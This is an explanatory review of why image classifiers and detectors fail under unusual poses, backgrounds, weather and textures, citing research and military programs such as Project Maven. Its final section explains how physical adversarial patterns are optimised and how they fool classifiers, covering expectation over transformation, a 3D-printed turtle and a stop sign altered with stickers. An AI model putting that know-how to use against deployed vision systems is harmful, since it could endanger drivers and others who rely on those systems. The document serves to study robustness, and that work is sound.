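Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three give its position: left or right, up or down, and near or far. The other three are angles. Yaw turns a car as if at a street corner, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, applied these numbers to three-dimensional computer models of objects. Each point v on an object's surface moves to

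v′ = R(yaw) · R(pitch) · R(roll) · v + (x, y, z)

where each R is a 3-by-3 rotation matrix. A program called a renderer then draws the object in its new pose. Its shape and surface stay the same, so the experimenters can test the effect of pose alone.

They bought about 100 such models and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. The classifier was Inception-v3, which labels 77.45 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. It scored slightly higher, 83.23 per cent, on renders of the 30 objects standing upright at ordinary distances, so rendering alone did not make the objects hard to recognise.

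Alcorn and colleagues then sampled poses at random, rotating each object to any angle and placing it anywhere that kept its centre in the frame. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in 3.09 per cent of poses, and lighting made little difference. The classifier was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. This supports the view that it failed because the objects' appearance had changed.

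The 97 per cent failure rate applies to randomly chosen poses, not to buses as they appear on a road. Real buses are rarely upside down, for example. Some of the random poses also put the object so far away that it looked small, or too close to fit in the frame, and the correct answers were mostly at the nearer distances. Alcorn and colleagues describe many, but not all, of the misclassified renders as recognisable to people.

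The researchers took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one pose parameter at a time to find the smallest change that caused an error. It was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. But the starting poses were random ones that the classifier happened to get right, and many were probably close to a pose that it got wrong. Objects in their standard view seem to tolerate more rotation. When Ollikka and colleagues turned objects 10 degrees from that view, five newer networks still scored between 91 and 100 per cent.

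Random search finds errors, but an attacker may want a particular wrong label. He then looks for the pose w that gives the target label t the highest probability:

maximise f_t(R(w)) over the six numbers in w

Here R(w) is the rendered picture and f_t is the probability that the classifier assigns to t. Ordinary renderers provide no gradient, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated one by slightly changing each number in w, which takes little computation because there are only six. This method reached the target in 92 per cent of attempts, against 78 per cent for a random search. However, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that each object had already produced most often.

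*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes ViewFool, a technique that generates viewpoints designed to make a model perform badly.

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether poses that fool one classifier fool others. They took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90 per cent confidence and showed them to two other ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 per cent of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4 per cent. AlexNet also misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference to its error rate. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10.1 per cent of the time. The classifiers seem to share a general weakness on unusual poses rather than specific errors. The detector YOLOv3, trained on COCO, did better but still misclassified 75.5 per cent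 of the poses in a test with 13 of the objects.

Retraining AlexNet on misclassified poses of 30 objects helped mainly with those same objects. Its error rate on them fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent. Thirty objects are very few, though, and Alcorn and colleagues accept that training on many more might give a better result.

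### Real objects in real rooms

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested the same weakness with photographs. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and assigned each person a random room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object. The worker lined the object up with a box on the phone screen, which had labelled faces and showed the required position. The researchers discarded nearly half of the 95,824 submissions, including many from people who did not own the object and photographed a screen instead, and kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object.

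Of these kinds, 113 also appear in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tested six leading ImageNet classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2018, on those 113 and reported a 40 to 45 per cent drop in performance compared with ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29 per cent right. Seven people scored around 95 per cent in a preliminary test, though they answered a looser question about which objects were in the scene.

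The share of the drop caused by rotation is harder to determine. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of 20 per cent between the best and worst rotations, and 15 per cent each for camera angle and room. They calculated these gaps by ranking the settings from best to worst within each class and then averaging across classes, which produces a gap even if the settings make no difference. With about 40 photographs per class in each room and an accuracy near 30 per cent, chance alone would make the best of four rooms look ten or more points better than the worst. This problem affects the estimates of how much each factor contributed, but not the overall drop.

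Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet images per class, and its accuracy rose only to 50 per cent. This is fair evidence that the objects' positions and surroundings mattered, because retraining should have fixed the problem if the main cause were some other difference between phone pictures of people's own belongings and ImageNet photographs. However, retraining one layer leaves all the earlier features unchanged.

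The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores showed no sign of closing in 2019, but it has since become much smaller. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares five newer models that match images to written class names. They score between 73.0 and 82.2 per cent on ObjectNet, each within 8 points of its ImageNet score. Some of this progress could come from training on ObjectNet pictures, which have been online for years.

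### How people compare when time is short

To compare networks directly with people, Ollikka and colleagues took 3D models of 51 kinds of object, including a violin, a cannon and a corkscrew, and rendered each without a background in 180 random rotations. Another network, EfficientNet, labelled all the renders. For each object, the researchers then chose an upright view, a rotated view EfficientNet labelled correctly and, where one existed, a rotated view it labelled wrongly, for a total of 147 images.

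Each image came with two answers, the right label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick" for a rotated stretcher. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. A flickering checkerboard followed for half a second to interrupt further processing, and then the two answers appeared. Everyone later repeated the task with no time limit, taking an average of two seconds per image. Each person saw each object in only one pose.

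Five image classifiers and seven models that handle both images and text took the same test. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
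| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The choice of images made the networks look worse than they would on random poses. Nearly half of the rotated pictures had fooled EfficientNet, although it fails on only 14.5 per cent of random poses. The five classifiers averaged 80.0 per cent accuracy on the pictures EfficientNet got right and 54.2 per cent on the others. Weighting these two results by how often EfficientNet succeeds and fails on random poses gives an average of about 76 per cent. This is still far below the accuracy of people with unlimited time, who were almost perfect on both kinds of picture.

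EfficientNet's failure rate is also much lower than the 97 per cent that Alcorn and colleagues found for Inception-v3. They also moved objects around the frame, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

At 40 milliseconds, people scored about the same as the classifiers. To find out whether they also made the same mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

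κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of images. If they agree on 79 per cent, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with the hurried people's errors.

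All the networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people mostly identified it correctly from its overall shape. People misidentified a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks did well, presumably because of its fine markings. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely on structure and networks on detail. They acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary an object's surface separately from its shape.

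The extra time evidently helps people. The brain may pass signals back and forth between visual areas, which the checkerboard would interrupt, or it may need longer to gather evidence. The classifiers process each picture in a fixed number of steps, so extra time does not help them.

Gemini's scores are the exception, and they are hard to explain from outside Google. The ability to reconsider a picture once given the two labels, which chat models share with people, is not enough to explain them, because Claude 3 Opus could do this too and scored below chance. Gemini may have been trained on more images of rotated objects, or even on these very objects, because the 3D models were available online. Ollikka and colleagues raise both possibilities but cannot decide between them. Wording also mattered somewhat, as rephrasing the question lowered Gemini's score on the hardest pictures from 95 to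 91 per cent.

### Newer models and the difference between naming and turning

All the models in that comparison are now old. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover newer models, but they mostly measure whether a model can tell how an object or scene is turned, not whether it can recognise it. These abilities are separate, since a model could recognise a bus from any side without being able to tell how far it had rotated. *Lost in Space?* (2026) finds that most models fail at relating two views geometrically rather than at identifying the objects in them.

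Openly available models are still poor at judging how far an object has rotated. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine of them, which correctly judged whether an object had rotated in 84.2 per cent of cases but whether it had turned by more or less than a right angle in only 37.1 per cent. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent on the second task, and people reach 93.3 per cent. Turning the whole picture, the simplest kind of rotation, also causes errors. Commercial models in *RotBench* (2025) almost always recognised upright photographs as upright but gave mixed results for photographs turned by 90 or 270 degrees.

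Leading commercial models are improving. *VISTA* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 identified the front of household appliances and their parts in 63 of 68 cases (93 per cent), compared with 38 (56 per cent) for GPT-4o. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of places in a scene when the viewpoint changes. No open model scored above 31 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39 per cent, and 85 per cent when the wrong answers lay farther from the right one. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6 per cent on the 24 artificial visual tasks in *AdaLoop* (2026) and 80.6 per cent on a version designed to be out of distribution, though only some of the 24 tasks involve three-dimensional views.

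These results make it plausible that current leading models also name rotated objects better than GPT-4o did in 2024, but they do not measure this. They also provide little evidence about the small detectors that run on cameras and drones.

### Accidental and unstable views

Some views mislead because of geometry rather than unfamiliarity. A painting seen exactly from the side is a thin line, which a person couldn't identify either. This is an accidental viewpoint, where a coincidence of alignment hides the object's true shape. Moving the camera a few degrees reveals the picture.

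Michalkiewicz and colleagues looked for such views in nine foundation models, large general-purpose models whose features other programs reuse. They reasoned that a small movement of the camera should change the features only slightly. For a view v, they defined an instability score:

instability(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over the neighbouring views u

Here f(v) is the list of features that the model computes for v, and d measures how much two lists differ. The researchers set the threshold so that about the top 3 per cent of views counted as unstable. They used 8,200 computer models of household goods, each rendered every 5 degrees around a full circle, and a collection of real videos filmed around everyday objects.

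They sorted the unstable views into accidental ones and ones that were merely rare in training. The front view of a mattress is a rare one. It shows the shape quite well, but one model described the mattress as a computer, apparently because training pictures contain many more closed laptops than mattresses from that angle. The nine models overlapped moderately on which views were accidental (an IoU of 0.52) and very little on which were rare (0.12), as one would expect if accidental views depend on the object's shape and rare ones on what each model learned from. The sorting was rough, and agreed with a human annotator about which views were accidental only 78.3 per cent of the time on average.

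Rare and accidental views both reduced accuracy. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's features. The classifier using features from CLIP, a widely used model, was right for 89.6 per cent of stable views of the household goods, 74.0 per cent of rare views and 63.2 per cent of accidental ones. In the real videos, rare views reduced accuracy less for some models. With SigLIP, for example, the figures were 99.9, 99.1 and 81.2 per cent. Newer models still have some of this weakness. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) finds that models including DINOv3 and SigLIP2 perform worse as the new view moves farther from the ones they were given.

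An error on a rare view counts as brittleness if people can still recognise the object. A truly accidental view lacks the information needed to recognise it, so an error there isn't brittleness and more training can't fix it. A second picture from a slightly different place can supply the missing information, so accidental views are less of a problem for a moving drone than for a fixed camera.

### The Air Force's missile test

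The best-known military example of a failure under a changed viewpoint comes from a remark by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official. Defense One published it in December 2021 under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program whose first data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile obliquely. When a second sensor viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", which Simpson blamed on the training data, although it had estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent.

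In the case Simpson described, the sensor and the number of missiles changed together with the angle, so it cannot prove that a new angle defeats target recognition, although people often cite it as proof. If the second sensor produced a different kind of image, that alone might explain the failure. Several missiles close together can also confuse a detector trained on pictures of one. Two sensors, two angles and either one or several missiles make eight possible combinations, and Simpson described only two.

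The 25 per cent figure could be the program's precision (the share of its reports that were correct) or its recall (the share of the missiles that it found). Simpson did not explain which he meant, how many images the test used or how well the program had done before the change.

Later articles add no independent evidence. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* relies on the same remark but describes the surface-to-surface missile as surface-to-air.

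Simpson was rightly more worried by the overconfidence than by the errors. If a program's confidence scores fall on images it handles badly, an operator can set a threshold that removes many of the errors. This does not work if the program remains 90 per cent confident on those images. But unfamiliar views do not always cause overconfidence. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, Inception-v3's typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, though it also made many errors with high confidence. Each program therefore has to be tested to see whether its scores fall on unfamiliar views.

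Simpson's explanation fits the laboratory evidence, since a model trained mostly on oblique views has had little chance to learn what a missile looks like from above. That gap might have been easy to fill. According to Defense One, armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery, for example, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles are much harder to get.

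## Weather, backgrounds and textures

A model may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because it learned to identify cows partly by the meadows around them. This can happen even though the cow looks the same in both places, unlike a missile, which looks different from above than from an oblique angle. Snow, darkness and new surroundings can cause the same kind of failure.

### Learning the grass instead of the cow

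Suppose a training set contains 500 cows and 500 camels, with 95 per cent of the cows on grass and 95 per cent of the camels on sand. A model that learns only "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right. Only its errors on the other 50 do much to push training towards what the animals look like. The rule also scores about 95 per cent on pictures held back from the same collection, but it labels every cow on a beach a camel.

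Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. It works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on others where the intended rule would still work. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the answer. Testing on held-back images from the same source could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify those images correctly.

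The same paper describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and had learned how common pneumonia was there. Shortcuts can also cause false alarms, as when a network labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People also use context, and recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but missing context affects them much less than it affects networks.

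### Cats in elephant skin

A shortcut can also lie on the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed networks and people pictures in which an object's shape and surface pointed to different answers. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the common design that slides grids of weights across an image.) The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures, including a cat with elephant skin, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined two source pictures only if all four networks in the test classified each one correctly.

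People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told there was no right or wrong answer.

| Viewer | Answers that followed shape | Answers that followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The shares leave out answers that matched neither cue, and these were a substantial fraction of the total for both people and networks.

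Networks can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture. A version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of photographs, against 92.9 per cent for the ordinary version. To stop texture from predicting the label, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape 81 per cent of the time. It also coped better than the ordinary network with almost every distortion they tried, except blur, although it had trained on none of them. The two networks had the same design, so the preference for texture comes largely from the training images.

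Later researchers dispute what the experiment measured. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the "texture" in these images kept its colour and pieces of outline, and filled more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match outlines. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a network may register an object's shape even when texture decides its answer. The percentages are therefore good evidence of which cue decides the answer when shape and texture conflict, but they do not measure how much a network relies on each cue in an ordinary picture of a cat. Such conflicts also occur outside the laboratory, for instance when snow covers a lorry or a crew repaints a tank.

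### Familiar animals at new sites

Biologists use camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, to photograph wild animals. The background at each site hardly changes, so the pictures can help test whether a model has learned the animals or the scenery. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures taken on even days at ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same ten sites and on pictures from nine new sites. The mix of species was similar in both tests.

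The classifier mislabelled 19 per cent of the animals at the familiar sites and 41 per cent at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 per cent. Cropping removes most of the background, so the background explains some of the errors. But the error rate for cropped pictures was still more than twice as high at the new sites, perhaps because sites also differ in ways that cropping doesn't remove, such as the lighting, the camera's flash and the strip of vegetation around the animal.

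Detecting an animal proved easier than identifying its species. Beery, Van Horn and Perona also trained Faster R-CNN detectors, whose average precision was about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones. When they used the most confident detection from each burst of up to five frames, average precision was about 85 at both. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training only the classifier on a small set of local pictures. They warned that accuracy can collapse in a new region, where the species as well as the backgrounds are unfamiliar.

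### Grading snow and fog

The effect of weather is hard to isolate because nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment in sunshine and in snow. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that instead uses software to apply 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several types of noise and blur, weather such as snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression.

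Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet. For fog, with E₁ to E₅ as the model's error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ as AlexNet's, the score is

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

A model's overall score is its average corruption error across all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error rate on clean photographs from its error rate at each of the five severity levels. Suppose AlexNet misclassified 40 per cent of clean photographs and an average of 80 per cent in fog, while a newer model misclassified 20 and 60 per cent. The newer model's corruption error would be 60/80, or 75 per cent, an apparent improvement on AlexNet. Its relative corruption error would be 40/40, or 100 per cent, because fog raises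 both models' error rates by 40 percentage points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 had a clean error rate of 23.9 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for AlexNet. ResNet-50's overall corruption score was 76.7, but relative scores had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

The severity levels are less uniform than they look. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changed the pixels of COCO photographs. The mildest fog changed them more than the heaviest JPEG compression did, and level 4 frost changed them slightly less than level 3. Pixel change is only a rough guide to difficulty, since brightening a picture changes every pixel but may hide nothing. The team also tested the detector YOLOv10 on simulated faults in cameras and their electronics, and found abrupt failures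 that the usual corruptions do not reproduce.

Another criticism is that ImageNet-C makes models look too fragile. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an objection that the benchmark treats every corrupted picture as unexpected, even when the model has already processed many pictures with the same corruption. A camera in a snowstorm records thousands of similar frames, and a system could adapt to them.

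### Current detectors and foundation models

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that newer detectors, including YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, also lose accuracy steadily as images are artificially corrupted more severely.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The scores are average precision out of 100, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

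| Detector | Clear day | Average of the four conditions | Share kept | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 43.7 | 73% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 50.1 | 75% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 50.9 | 75% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 45.0 | 80% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 19.2 | 69% | 63% |

Fog barely lowered the detectors' scores, while rain and snow lowered them by 16 to 35 per cent and night by at least half. The overall night loss is inflated because each class counts equally, so trucks and buses make up half of the score even though the night pictures contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. At night, scores fell by 22 to 34 per cent for cars and 35 to 49 per cent for people. YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55 per cent on a clear day to 36 per cent at night.

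The two sets of pictures also differ in more than weather. The clear scenes come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, which was filmed in a different country. Buses lost about half of their score in rain and snow, while cars lost little. The weather might have caused this, or the buses in ACDC might have looked different. Clear daytime scenes from the second country would have helped to separate the two explanations.

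In every condition, the YOLO detectors' confidence scores differed from the share of detections that were correct by an average of less than 3 percentage points. DETR's average gap grew from 44 points on clear days to 58 at night. The Air Force's experimental missile recogniser became overconfident in bad conditions, but the YOLO results show that not every detector does. The comparison covers only the boxes a detector produces, so it leaves out the people the detector misses.

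Foundation models that do well on clean images don't always do well on damaged ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against 30.0 for SigLIP 2, even though SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (89.1 per cent against 88.4). *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports tests across six fields of use, in which ALIGN was the most accurate model on clean images. When the task was recognising people, however, minimal noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy almost to chance, while CLIP and SigLIP held up.

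### What the Project Maven figures measure

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017, uses computer vision to find objects in drone and satellite images. According to Air Force Times's account of a February 2024 Bloomberg report, human analysts correctly identify objects 84 per cent of the time and Maven roughly 60 per cent, but Maven's rate drops below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the 60 and 84 per cent figures come from tests and that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg's report opens with a 2020 exercise in which Maven picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), but the percentages may not come from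 that exercise.

Neither summary states which objects the tests covered, how many images they used or whether 60 per cent means precision or recall. Neither gives the analysts' success rate in bad weather. Cloud or snow may have hidden some objects from everyone, so the fall from 60 to below 30 per cent may not all be due to brittleness. The 24-point gap between Maven and the analysts concerns general accuracy rather than the effect of bad conditions.

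The team had seen the effect of new surroundings in its first deployment, which Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, described in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, but the deployment site had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that were missing from some of the training videos. Shanahan said the system still worked but needed refining during its first five days there. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts its accuracy on people, vehicles and building types at about 80 per cent after a week of trials. That figure is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent for 2024, because it covers video from one type of drone and the later system also drew on satellites.

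Later figures suggest that the problem persisted. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also performed poorly in snow in Ukraine. This resembles the camera-trap result, though jungle also hides people. A percentage in a book review is also weak evidence of test performance. The Wire China notes that Manson reports for Bloomberg, so the figures may share sources with those from 2024.

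According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Development ran in 90-day cycles that ended in military exercises, so such faults could show up before an operation.

### Whether more data solves the problem

Training on more images, from more places and in more kinds of weather, is an obvious remedy, but it could raise accuracy everywhere without narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Mahin and colleagues' results illustrate the difference, although all their detectors were trained on the same images. YOLO11m beat the much smaller YOLOv8n by 8 points on clear days and 7 in bad conditions, so its score did not drop any less when conditions worsened. Faster R-CNN lost the smallest share of its score in bad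 conditions but still scored lower than YOLO11m in every condition. A buyer should therefore choose YOLO11m, but should not expect its clear-day score to hold at night.

Adding training pictures from the same sites does little to improve accuracy at new ones. When Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained on half of their cropped pictures from each site instead of a quarter, accuracy at new sites rose from 80.6 to 83.0 per cent, and using all of them added only 0.4 points. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though they expected that many more would narrow the gap between familiar and new sites. They estimated that a classifier needs 20 times as many examples of an animal to do as well at new sites as at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from trend lines that fit the data loosely.

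Progress since 2020, including a much smaller gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores, suggests that very large image collections help more than Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that year. Their argument was that scale does not remove shortcuts, because cows, for example, are usually on grass in the real world. A million cow photographs may have the same 95 per cent on grass as 500 do, but they would also include 50,000 cows elsewhere, instead of 25, and a large model can learn a good deal from those.

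Some of that progress may come from training on similar conditions. A collection of images taken from the web contains plenty of snow and fog, so a model trained on it may do well in snow because it has seen snow before. That is still useful to a driver in winter, but it does not imply that the model will cope with conditions it has never seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions in their benchmark partly for this reason, citing earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not cope with others.

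The choice of images can matter more than their number. The repainted ImageNet had no more pictures than the original, but texture no longer predicted the label, and the network trained on it coped with many distortions that were absent from its training images. However, developers can only remove the misleading patterns they think of. Maven's developers could have collected pictures of tanks in snow before the war in Ukraine, but the models also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

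## Adversarial patterns on real objects

Snow, darkness and unfamiliar angles make detectors fail, but they also interfere with adversarial patterns printed on real objects and taken outdoors. An attacker who edits a digital image chooses the exact pixel values that reach the model, while one who wears a patterned shirt controls only what is printed on the cloth. The physical attack works only if enough of the pattern survives when the camera captures it.

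### What a pattern has to survive

When a man holds a printed adversarial pattern 40 centimetres wide against his chest, the camera's image of it differs from the computed pattern. The printer cannot reproduce every colour in the file. Shade darkens the sheet, and a low sun turns it orange. The sheet looks narrower when the man turns, and if he wears the pattern on a shirt instead, folds hide some parts of it and stretch others. The camera then adds noise, corrects the colours, sharpens the edges and compresses the frame, and these steps vary between camera models.

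Fine detail is especially likely to be lost at a distance. If the camera records frames 1,920 pixels wide across a 60-degree field of view, and the detector shrinks them to 640, the sheet is about 44 pixels wide at 5 metres and 11 at 20 metres. Each of those 11 pixels averages the colours across more than 3 centimetres of paper, so a speckle of small dots blurs into a flat, muddy colour. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) identify this mixing of colours as a little-studied weakness of earlier patterns.

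Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone held roughly square to the page, and found that they could still fool a classifier. In *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) varied the distance and angle and found that adversarial images mostly lost their effect. They argued that a car would misread an altered stop sign only briefly, because its camera captures the sign from many distances as it approaches.

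### Expectation over transformation

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) accepted that standard attacks weaken as the view changes, so they included changes of view in the calculation of the attack. They named their method expectation over transformation.

Let x be the colours on an object's surface and x′ the altered colours. A transformation t turns the surface into a picture of the object, seen for instance from 3 metres away, 20 degrees to the left, in dim light. T is the range of conditions that the attacker expects, with their frequencies. The method looks for the x′ that does best on average:

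maximise E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T

E is the average over the conditions in T. The first term rewards a high probability for the label the attacker wants. In the second term, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original under the same conditions, and λ sets how heavily the formula penalises that difference. The program cannot average over infinitely many conditions, so it draws a few dozen at random, takes a gradient step to improve the average result across them, and repeats with a new draw.

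The logarithm favors patterns that work moderately well across all of T. For example, if T contains only a front view and a side view, equally often, pattern A might give the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while pattern B gives it 0.45 from both. A has the higher average probability, 0.50 against 0.45. But the average logarithm is about −2.3 for A and −0.8 for B, so the method selects B.

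Solid objects need one more step, because the attacker changes the object's surface but the model receives an image of it. Athalye and colleagues used a renderer to compute the image from the surface colours. For a fixed pose and lighting, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so it is easy to calculate how repainting the surface would change the image. For objects they meant to manufacture, they also added camera noise, lighting changes and the colour errors of a 3D printer to the distribution of transformations, T.

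Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Patterns that work from many sides therefore tend to be easier to notice than the faint speckle that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. T is also only the attacker's guess about real-world conditions, so a pattern that does well on the formula may still fail in rain if the attacker left rain out.

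### From a turtle to a T-shirt

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. They took 3D models of ten kinds of object, chose 20 wrong labels at random for each, and computed a surface for every combination. On average, the classifier Inception-v3 gave the chosen label in 83.4 per cent of random poses, though the rate was far lower for some surfaces.

They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from a variety of viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 per cent of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 per cent and recognised a turtle in 2 per cent. The other object, a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso", received that label in 59 per cent of its photographs and was recognised as a baseball in 10 per cent. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the printing did not cause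 the errors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes this as perhaps the first demonstration that an adversarial pattern on a complex solid shape can fool a classifier from different angles.

The turtle shows that an adversarial pattern can still work when the viewpoint changes. It is much weaker evidence about real systems, because the experimenters had full access to the classifier and printed only two objects.

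*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, also from 2017, reports the best-known road-sign experiment. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. The classifier they attacked labelled it a speed limit sign, as they intended, in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. However, they attacked only a classifier, and a car has to find a sign in the street before it can classify it.

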